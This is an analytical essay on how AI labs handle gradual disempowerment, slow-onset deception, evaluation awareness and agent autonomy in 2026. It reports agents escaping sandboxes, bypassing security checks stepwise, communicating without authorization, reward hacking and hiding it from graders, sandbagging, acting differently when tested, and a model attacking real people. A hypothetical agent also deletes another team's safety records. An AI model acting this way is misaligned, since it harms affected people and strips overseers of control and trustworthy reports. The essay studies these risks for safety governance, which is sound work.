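Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. They studied what they call "situational disempowerment", which can happen in three ways. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, which distorts their picture of reality. It might pressure them into putting economic growth above conservation, against their own values.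 Or it might write their public comment for them and misstate their position, so their action doesn't match their values.

Transcripts rarely show a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential for distorted action, while outsourcing many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

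Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds each appeared in at least one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

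The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distorted value judgments, but their method could only catch people who revealed the problem in the same conversation, so these figures are probably lower bounds.

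Another finding bears more directly on the argument's fourth step, about AI pursuing rewards that are bad for people. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make them more disempowering. The share of rated conversations with that level of potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who submitted ratings could explain it.

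The study covers one week of one company's consumer product, and one Claude model graded conversations with other Claude models. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. This is a lenient standard, since a grader who called every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases. The rates are useful as rough estimates, but small differences between them may not mean much.

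The study has a bigger limitation as evidence about gradual disempowerment. Its definition deliberately excludes most loss of skill, and it doesn't count handing Claude a technical task as disempowerment at all. A software company that replaced all its programmers with Claude and was happy with the results would barely affect the study's measurements, even though this is the kind of handover that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection. They think people will probably compete with people who work alongside AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those AI-assisted teams win because they are efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people nominally still do it. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

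Anthropic stresses that Claude's influence on personal decisions is helpful in the vast majority of cases. People's own feelings may not reveal much about the larger risk either way. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and linked their habits to the control they felt they were gaining. Each user could be gaining control while people as a group lose influence. For example, an employee who uses AI to finish a report in half the time has more control over the afternoon, but the employer also learns that it needs fewer employees.

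### Who works on it at the labs

OpenAI now has a team responsible for something close to this risk. Ball's Strategic Futures team, which he joined in July 2026, asks how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. He calls the concentration of power the largest and most serious category of long-run risk. His account of how states could stop needing their people covers most of what a threat model would include, though he presents it as his own view, not OpenAI's.

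The team does less well on measurement and authority. In his launch essay, Ball proposes no metric and no threshold that would require anyone to act. According to *That Untravell'd World*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, the team reports to the chief strategy officer and shapes policy on catastrophic risk, the labor market and relations between labs and governments. It also works with the Preparedness team on OpenAI's internal governance. That could give it real influence, but Ball describes no power to delay a release or change a product, and it isn't obvious which release he would delay.

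Anthropic is stronger on measurement. It has a Societal Impacts team and economists who publish data on how people use Claude, and the disempowerment study gave it a method it can repeat. However, the study doesn't propose a threshold rate of disempowerment above which Anthropic should retrain or withhold a model. Without one, a later study could find that the rate had doubled, and nobody would be obliged to act. The study also measures only the disempowerment of individuals, so someone else would still need to measure the effects on the economy and the state.

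Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four areas of risk, including "structural risks", which arise from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting. The paper explicitly focuses on misuse and misalignment. This is a reasonable choice for a technical paper, but it doesn't give structural risks an owner.

By the four tests, OpenAI has a named team and a partial threat model, and Anthropic has a partial measurement. Neither has published a rule that gives anyone authority to act on gradual disempowerment. Even an unpublished threshold would be hard to set, because no lab can measure the harm alone.

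### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

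The report relied on unnamed sources for the views inside Anthropic, but it also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AI systems could distribute an economy's resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

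Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

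Someone can consistently want AI to design drugs and people to make laws, but Amodei's distinction offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because that harm comes about through the tasks AI completes. In the imaginary country, AI does the accounts, drafts the budget and answers questions from the public, which changes the government's incentives even though AI never governs anything. Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code by September 2026.

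Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political gain while building much the same products. That seems at least partly fair, since Meta and OpenAI are also automating work, and opposing a handover of society doesn't settle which products they shouldn't sell. Amodei was somewhat more specific when he said that deployment may need to slow or stop if automation threatens severe job disruption. But in the reported remarks he didn't say how much disruption would be too much, or who would decide.

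### Would aligned AI or property protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to preserve people's influence. Every system in the imaginary country does what its user wants. The companies want lower costs and the ministry wants a good budget, but nobody has asked for a society that still needs its citizens.

A more hopeful version of this objection is that aligned AI would help people notice the problem and organize against it. A household's assistant could explain the rationing decision, find others who object and help them draft a law. This would matter a great deal, and it's the best reason to think that better alignment would reduce the risk. But a company that fully understands the danger may still automate because its competitors will. Preventing that requires agreements across a whole industry, and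 often across borders. Aligned AI might be good at negotiating these agreements, but it would be unwise to count on that.

Property might protect people's standard of living better than it protects their influence. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from nearly all of it to 1%. People would be about as rich as before, on average, but they would control only 1% of income. Retired people can live well on savings without working, but they do so in countries where the state still depends on younger workers and enforces the pensioners' claims. Property rights only hold if someone enforces them, and many people own very little. Widely shared ownership of AI companies would make the outcome less bad and could preserve some influence through shareholders' votes, but it would need a government willing to arrange and defend it.

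### Could people take the influence back?

Most small handovers are probably easy to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose, for good, both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it isn't enough. Much worrying change wouldn't meet this standard, perhaps including the electricity decision, since the country could still retrain officials and diversify its taxes.

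Returning work from AI systems to people gets harder over time. The first company to bring back human staff has higher costs than its competitors, and a ministry that has gone ten years without training budget officials can't hire them in a month. People can in principle reverse course as long as they hold legal authority over the systems, but they also need the skills and money to use that authority.

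Ball has a different objection, based on what has happened so far. In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, Ball (2026) rejects what he calls the "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and disempowerment than it has. This is decent evidence against the fastest forecasts but weaker evidence against a slow process, especially if companies take years to reorganize around a new technology. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and said that much of liberalism might "have to go out the window" if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones.

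*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, along with another account of gradual catastrophe, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI development needs customers, investors and political permission, and mass unemployment might reduce all three. A backlash or a financial crash could halt disempowerment long before it became permanent. But governments afraid of falling behind their rivals might pay for AI even if their own citizens turned against it.

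### Should governments own this risk?

Governments have most of the tools. Unlike labs, they can tax companies that run on AI, write labor law, decide which government decisions an official must make, and pay for the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* likewise puts much of the risk management "downstream", in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs. There is also a democratic argument against leaving this to labs. If the worry is that a few companies will end up shaping society, it seems odd to ask the same companies to decide how much human influence is enough. Ball accepts that no company or industry can answer these questions alone.

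Before he joined OpenAI, Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", since the people have an impulse and the government responds. Democracies handle many problems this way, and it often works, but waiting to react works less well when the harm is a decline in the public's ability to make the government respond. The state also has a conflict of interest, because automating its own work saves money and makes it less dependent on its citizens. The pressure to automate grows if a rival country does it faster.

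Making governments responsible for this risk still seems more justified than leaving all of it to labs, but labs bear some responsibility too. They choose what their models encourage people to delegate, and they can see much of what people do delegate. Anthropic could study 1.5 million conversations from a single week because it already held them, whereas a national statistics office would have to ask the company for access.

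## Deception that develops slowly

A lab can look for deception in its own models, unlike gradual disempowerment, but it has to look at the right time. "Slow-onset deception" (not an established term) describes deceptive behavior that appears or gets worse over one long task, a training run, or several generations of models. A model deceives in this sense if it gives people, or the software that checks its work, a false picture of what it is doing.

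Release tests usually examine a finished model. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the model no longer learns from its conversations, which makes testing before release more informative. But a frozen model can still behave differently in the tenth hour of a task than in the first, because it is working from a longer record of what it has done. Testing the finished model also gives little evidence of how training produced a behavior or what the next model will be like.

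Much of the evidence concerns behaviors related to deception, such as losing track of instructions or cheating at a task. These give a model something it could conceal, but they count as deception only if the model also misleads someone.

### Within one long task

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running software, to complete a task. Agents sometimes move away from the goal they were given, which researchers call "goal drift". Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in settings with competing goals, or had them pursue a second goal for a while as a means to the first. They measured how far each agent departed from a neutral baseline. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and the researchers pressured them to change course. This seems to happen partly because agents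 increasingly copy patterns in their own record as it grows. For example, an agent that has bought the same stock 40 times for a good reason may buy it again after the reason has gone.

Newer agents do better, with one exception. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. This could matter to a company that has one model take over a job from another. In both experiments the researchers applied the pressure deliberately, so the results don't show how often agents drift in ordinary work. An agent can also drift from its goal without hiding it.

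OpenAI has seen related problems in real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. For one research task, it was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and also posted them on a public website, because the task's guidelines said to. Earlier models had given up on that step.

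In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A check on single actions can miss this, though the case isn't a good example of deception because the model told the user what it was doing. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

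A release test made up of one-hour tasks can show whether an agent follows an instruction in the first hour, but not whether it still follows it the next day. Longer tests would help, but they take more time and computing power, and testers are short of both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

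### Why a clean test can miss a rare behavior

Suppose a model deceives its user once in every 10,000 hours of work, on average, and the risk is the same in every hour. Before release, the lab runs 1,000 one-hour tests. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of containing no deception, so the chance that the lab sees none in all 1,000 tests is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

Customers then run 10,000 sessions of 20 hours each, or 200,000 hours in total. The expected number of deceptions is 20, and the chance of none is about two in a billion. Each session has only a 1 in 500 chance of including one, so most customers would have no reason to complain.

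After 1,000 hours of testing with no deception found, the lab can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 hours. But the true rate in this example is 30 times lower than that. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior even once, the lab would need about 30,000 hours of testing if reviewers caught every case, or about 60,000 if they missed half. Because reviewers do miss cases, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds, as it explains in its account of cheating in evaluations.

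Testers can find problems faster by designing tasks that tempt a model to deceive, but these tasks don't show how often the problems would occur in ordinary use. The assumption of a constant risk also favors the lab, because no number of one-hour tests will find a behavior that only begins after ten hours.

The risk probably isn't constant in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company studied how agents in separate tests had come to exchange messages without permission. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to join in. Agents also mostly discussed the hardest tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were only 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

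### Across a training run

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call "reward hacking", training will strengthen that too. A behavior that first appears by chance can become common by the end of training.

OpenAI found signs of this when it reviewed the models' actions, final answers and chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) in millions of recorded task attempts from past training and tests. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate at which agents communicated without authorization stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to pass on, rose sharply.

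Someone tracking only the total would have seen no reason to worry. Suppose 100 of every million attempts involve unauthorized messages throughout the run, but the number of serious ones rises from 2 to 30. To notice the change, a lab has to decide in advance which messages are serious and count them separately. OpenAI made this count only after the incident.

Cheating also became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and in one run the agents increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they weren't meant to use. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly, and training rewarded it for this. Most of the cheating was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that people often want an agent to find shortcuts, so it can be hard to say where cheating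 begins.

Some of the behavior was clearly deceptive, because models tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them. They were open about this in their written reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the records its graders and monitors relied on. There was little evidence that the models were trying to mislead human reviewers. This is less alarming than a model successfully deceiving its developers, but it's still a bad sign that training produced these attempts.

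OpenAI chose these runs because they led to an incident, so they don't show how common such trends are. A search that relies heavily on written reasoning could also miss deception that leaves no trace there. It's also unclear whether learning to cheat makes a model deceptive in unrelated work, since the two behaviors can increase together without one causing the other. However, OpenAI does believe that agents it had rewarded for working together through an official tool generalized from this to cooperating through unapproved channels.

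A release test could catch any of these behaviors in the finished model, if testers thought to look for them. But it would miss the trend and come after training had reinforced them. Running the same test on copies of the model saved during training would show the trend earlier, though the test would have to separate mild cases from serious ones.

### Across model generations

A trend across generations is even harder to detect, because the lab tests each new model separately and each may pass. Suppose the rate of deception in the earlier example doubles with each generation, while the lab still runs the same 1,000 hours of tests and customers still use each model for 200,000 hours.

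| Generation | Deceptions per 10,000 hours | Chance that the test finds none | Expected deceptions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 90% | 20 |
| Second | 2 | 82% | 40 |
| Third | 4 | 67% | 80 |
| Fourth | 8 | 45% | 160 |

There is a 22% chance that all four tests find nothing, even though the fourth model deceives people eight times as often as the first. If the fourth test finds one case, the lab might reasonably treat it as a fluke. Pooling results across model generations would make the trend easier to spot, but someone has to keep the old tests comparable with the new ones and be responsible for looking for the trend.

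No published series of measurements shows deception itself rising this way, but there is better evidence about abilities that would make deception harder to catch. AISI has been tracking these abilities since May 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI gave models math problems without letting them write any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still difficult to sustain over tens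 of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and doesn't know how often models do it in real use. A deceptive model with these abilities would reveal less in its written reasoning, though having them doesn't mean a model is deceptive.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write, and so can training on text that other models produced. Training on such text is also one way for a trait to pass from one generation to the next without anyone intending it.

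The jump from 6 minutes to 40 also suggests that "slow" can be misleading. Taylor and colleagues found that some properties weakened faster than they expected. A lab that expected a steady trend and planned to act once it got bad enough might have only one generation's warning.

### When a model suspects a test

AISI also looked at how often models consider whether someone is testing them. 凤凰网, citing AISI's findings, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before release. A rate this high makes good results harder to interpret, even though a model that considers the possibility may not believe it or act on it. The model may behave well in general or only when it suspects a test, and the remaining 4% of runs are too few to tell which.

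Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is simulated. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studies a case in which a Claude model attacked real people outside its assigned test. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

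Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that double-checks its work during a test could count the same as one that avoids telling a lie.

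Two small pieces of evidence point in different directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a test of agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a lab that tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated the cheating nearly fivefold.

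The same experimenter almost dismissed some of Fable 5.2's cheating as a mistake by the graders, because the model's description of its work sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the description differed slightly from the ones the code used.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect, and giving it a false purpose had a large effect in the opposite direction. An agent that thinks testers are measuring persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would otherwise obey.

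A lab can't apply a simple correction to a test score, because awareness of being tested made one model look better than it was, while misunderstanding the purpose of a test may have made others look worse. Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use is probably the most useful check, and OpenAI has begun to track that difference. Until a lab has made this comparison for a model, one good score is weak evidence that the model is honest.

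### Who owns it

OpenAI has two research categories on deception, "sandbagging" and "undermining safeguards". Sandbagging is a model's ability and tendency to respond significantly differently to tests than it does under real conditions. Undermining safeguards includes colluding with other models to get around protections, and explicitly covers sabotaging those protections "over time". OpenAI has therefore recognized the risk of slowly developing deception, at least on paper.

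OpenAI puts a risk in a research category either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken protections against other dangers. The second reason fits deception well. A model that lies about its biology skills could lead OpenAI to rate it too low and release it without safeguards. That seems like a reason to give deception more weight, since it could distort the measurements for all three tracked categories at once.

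The planned responses have a similar weakness. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it will find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. Both are sensible, but someone has to notice the sandbagging first. If a model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI will require protections that work despite this, but, as with autonomy, only if the model is rated High or Critical for something else. A model that concealed its abilities well enough might never get that rating. This matters less for Astra, which already has such a rating.

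When AISI reviewed sandbagging in December 2025, it found that models could sometimes do it when prompted but had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That was reassuring about the models of 2025, but labs have since released several more generations, which are much more aware of when they are being tested.

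Deception does better than gradual disempowerment on the four tests of ownership. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work on it, and they have partial threat models and many measurements but no published threshold for delaying a release.

OpenAI acted without such a rule when it paused staff access to its long-running model and restored it only after adding safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but thought it was bad news that a lab doing this counted as good news. An OpenAI employee he quotes said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. Someone had the authority to act, but OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or how bad the behavior had to be, so it's hard to predict whether the company would do the same under more commercial pressure.

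### Does continuous monitoring cover the gap?

OpenAI would say that it no longer relies on a single test before release. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 3, 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to bring out bad behavior. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal monitoring, which starts with probes of a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to AI reviewers and eventually to people.

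Monitoring real sessions works well for long tasks. After the pause, OpenAI built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time, and can stop the session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Monitoring also solves much of the problem of rare behavior, because all 200,000 hours of use provide evidence. But that evidence arrives after the model is in use, so monitoring works best when the first users are few and the harm is reversible.

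OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This goes further than OpenAI's published rules for training runs, and the company is still working on a framework for it. If OpenAI makes the requirement binding, a rise in serious misconduct partway through training could stop a run.

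Outsiders have started to check this work too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Six weeks may be enough to find flaws in the tests, but not to follow a trend across several models.

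A more serious doubt is whether monitors will keep working. AISI considers them useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the weakening it describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) will reverse by itself.

Mowshowitz also worries about what labs do with the problems they find. He compares patching one issue after another to "sitting on a time bomb". If a monitor catches nine kinds of deception out of ten and the lab trains those nine away, the alarms will stop even though the tenth remains. OpenAI's experience offers some evidence against this worry, because training the model to do better on tests based on real incidents also made it safer in use. It is much harder to establish how far that improvement extends to undetected kinds of deception.

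Trends across model generations remain the least covered of the three time scales. A lab can monitor every session of every model and still have nobody responsible for checking whether deception is worse in this year's models than in last year's, and for stopping a release if it is. AISI makes some of these comparisons across companies, but it is a research organization and needs a lab or a government to act on them.

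## Autonomy between a tool and a superintelligence

Deception and goal drift matter more when a model can work for days without direction. An agent that runs a lab's experiments over a long weekend could have this mid-term autonomy and still fall well short of superintelligence. OpenAI tracked autonomy as a separate danger in 2023, but now tracks only the part that concerns AI research.

### How OpenAI split the category

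In the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set four levels for "model autonomy". Most of their contents have a rough equivalent in the 2025 version:

| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Closest equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | None |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server or finishing a job on a freelancing site | None |
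| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a lab's own code | Self-improvement (tracked) |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit, or escape through the lab's security | Autonomous replication (research) |
| Critical | Do AI research with no human help | Self-improvement (tracked) |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI couldn't release a model still rated High after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated Critical. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to survive and copy itself would be very difficult to control, and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down.

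The 2025 split removed less than it seems to, mainly the Critical threshold for replication and escape. Before the split, the only ability at the High level was AI research, which OpenAI kept as a tracked category. A model that could run a fraud ring for a month but could not do machine learning research would have counted as Medium, so OpenAI could have released it.

OpenAI said that the threat models for the parts it stopped tracking were "not yet sufficiently mature", and that self-improvement needed different tests from the rest. This is a fair reason for separating them. It's less clear why the parts with immature threat models should have no threshold, since OpenAI had worked with speculative thresholds for the previous 16 months.

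The framework moved the parts it stopped tracking into two research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out one of the framework's High-level threats, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm.

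### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI plans to respond to autonomous replication by converting it to a tracked category, but it doesn't say what finding would lead to this or set a deadline for it. It said it would decide how long-range autonomy should affect its governance "as this category matures", including by setting milestones for safeguards in internal and external use. It also committed to reviewing the whole framework at least once a year.

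Nearly 20 months later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such milestones, and it hasn't made either autonomy category a tracked one. It may still have kept its promise of a yearly review, because a review that changed nothing would count.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 goes further, dividing loss of control into three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. In the middle tier, a model does expert-level work on long tasks and can evade detection. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods and hides well enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI's examples for the top tier include acquiring resources "against active countermeasures",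 which is close to autonomous replication.

OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. Such estimates seem to require a threat model, so either OpenAI's threat models have matured since 2025 or the estimates are rough, and probably both are partly true. If the threat models have matured, OpenAI has a weaker reason for leaving autonomy off the tracked list.

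The tiers partly substitute for tracking, because an unacceptable loss-of-control risk can block a release, which no result in a research category can do. But the tiers are exploratory outside self-improvement, and they don't come with a fixed set of safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical cybersecurity rating halts development, whereas placing a model in the top loss-of-control tier leads to a judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

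The middle tier also combines two abilities, and a model could have one without the other. A model that does expert work for days but is bad at hiding what it does wouldn't clearly belong in that tier, though it could still cause a serious accident.

### How fast autonomy grew

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". It pays skilled people to do software and research tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

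The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years. o3, which OpenAI released in the same month that it split the autonomy category, had a time horizon of nearly two hours.

By June 2026, METR could no longer give a reliable figure for the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports three very different results depending on how METR scored the cheating. The last column is a rough calculation that starts from two hours for o3 and assumes 14 months between the measurements.

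| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | 5.6 months |
| Leaves those attempts out | About 71 hours | 2.7 months |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Under 2 months |

METR doesn't consider any of these time horizons robust. Still, even the strictest scoring gives faster growth than the old trend.

METR is also short of difficult tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or more. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

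OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be measurable before the company will track it. If OpenAI applies that rule strictly, the case for tracking autonomy gets weaker as models get better at long tasks, because testers run out of tasks that are long enough. A model that cheats on its tests weakens the case further by making its autonomy harder to measure, even though cheating is a reason for more concern.

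OpenAI's own figures come from real work, so they avoid some of these problems. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

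A follow-up post, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

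These agents still depend on people. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully over the six months to July involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal part of their output. The agents OpenAI's researchers use are therefore something between a tool and a colleague. The figures don't show how the agents would behave without human intervention.

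They do raise the question of how close OpenAI is to its High threshold for self-improvement, the part of autonomy that it kept on the tracked list. A model is rated High if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI rated Astra below that level the same month it announced its automated intern. The two statements are compatible, since an intern who needs correcting on many long tasks is not a mid-career engineer. But a company whose agents work three times as many hours as its researchers can't be very far from the threshold, and OpenAI has to judge when it gets there.

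### An unreleased model that works for five days

A hypothetical lab follows OpenAI's two frameworks exactly and builds a model to manage experiments. The model runs for five days at a time, starting jobs, repairing broken ones and deleting old files. Twelve researchers use it and let it work with their credentials. The lab doesn't plan to release the model, which scores just below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. On the fourth day, storage runs low, and the model deletes the records of another team's safety tests to make room.

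If the model was a substantial advance, the lab had to test it even for internal use. But the required tests concern the three tracked categories, and the model is below the threshold in each. Some changes to the case would bring in further duties:

| Change to the case | What the lab would also have to do |
|---|---|
| The lab plans to release the model | Assess loss of control before release, and hold the model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
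| The model is High in cybersecurity | Meet a stricter security standard, and add safeguards against misalignment if internal use is "large-scale" |
| The model is High in self-improvement | Meet the stricter security standard |
| The model is Critical in any tracked category | Halt development until the lab has specified adequate safeguards |
| Thousands of employees use the model | Nothing more, unless the model is also High in cybersecurity |

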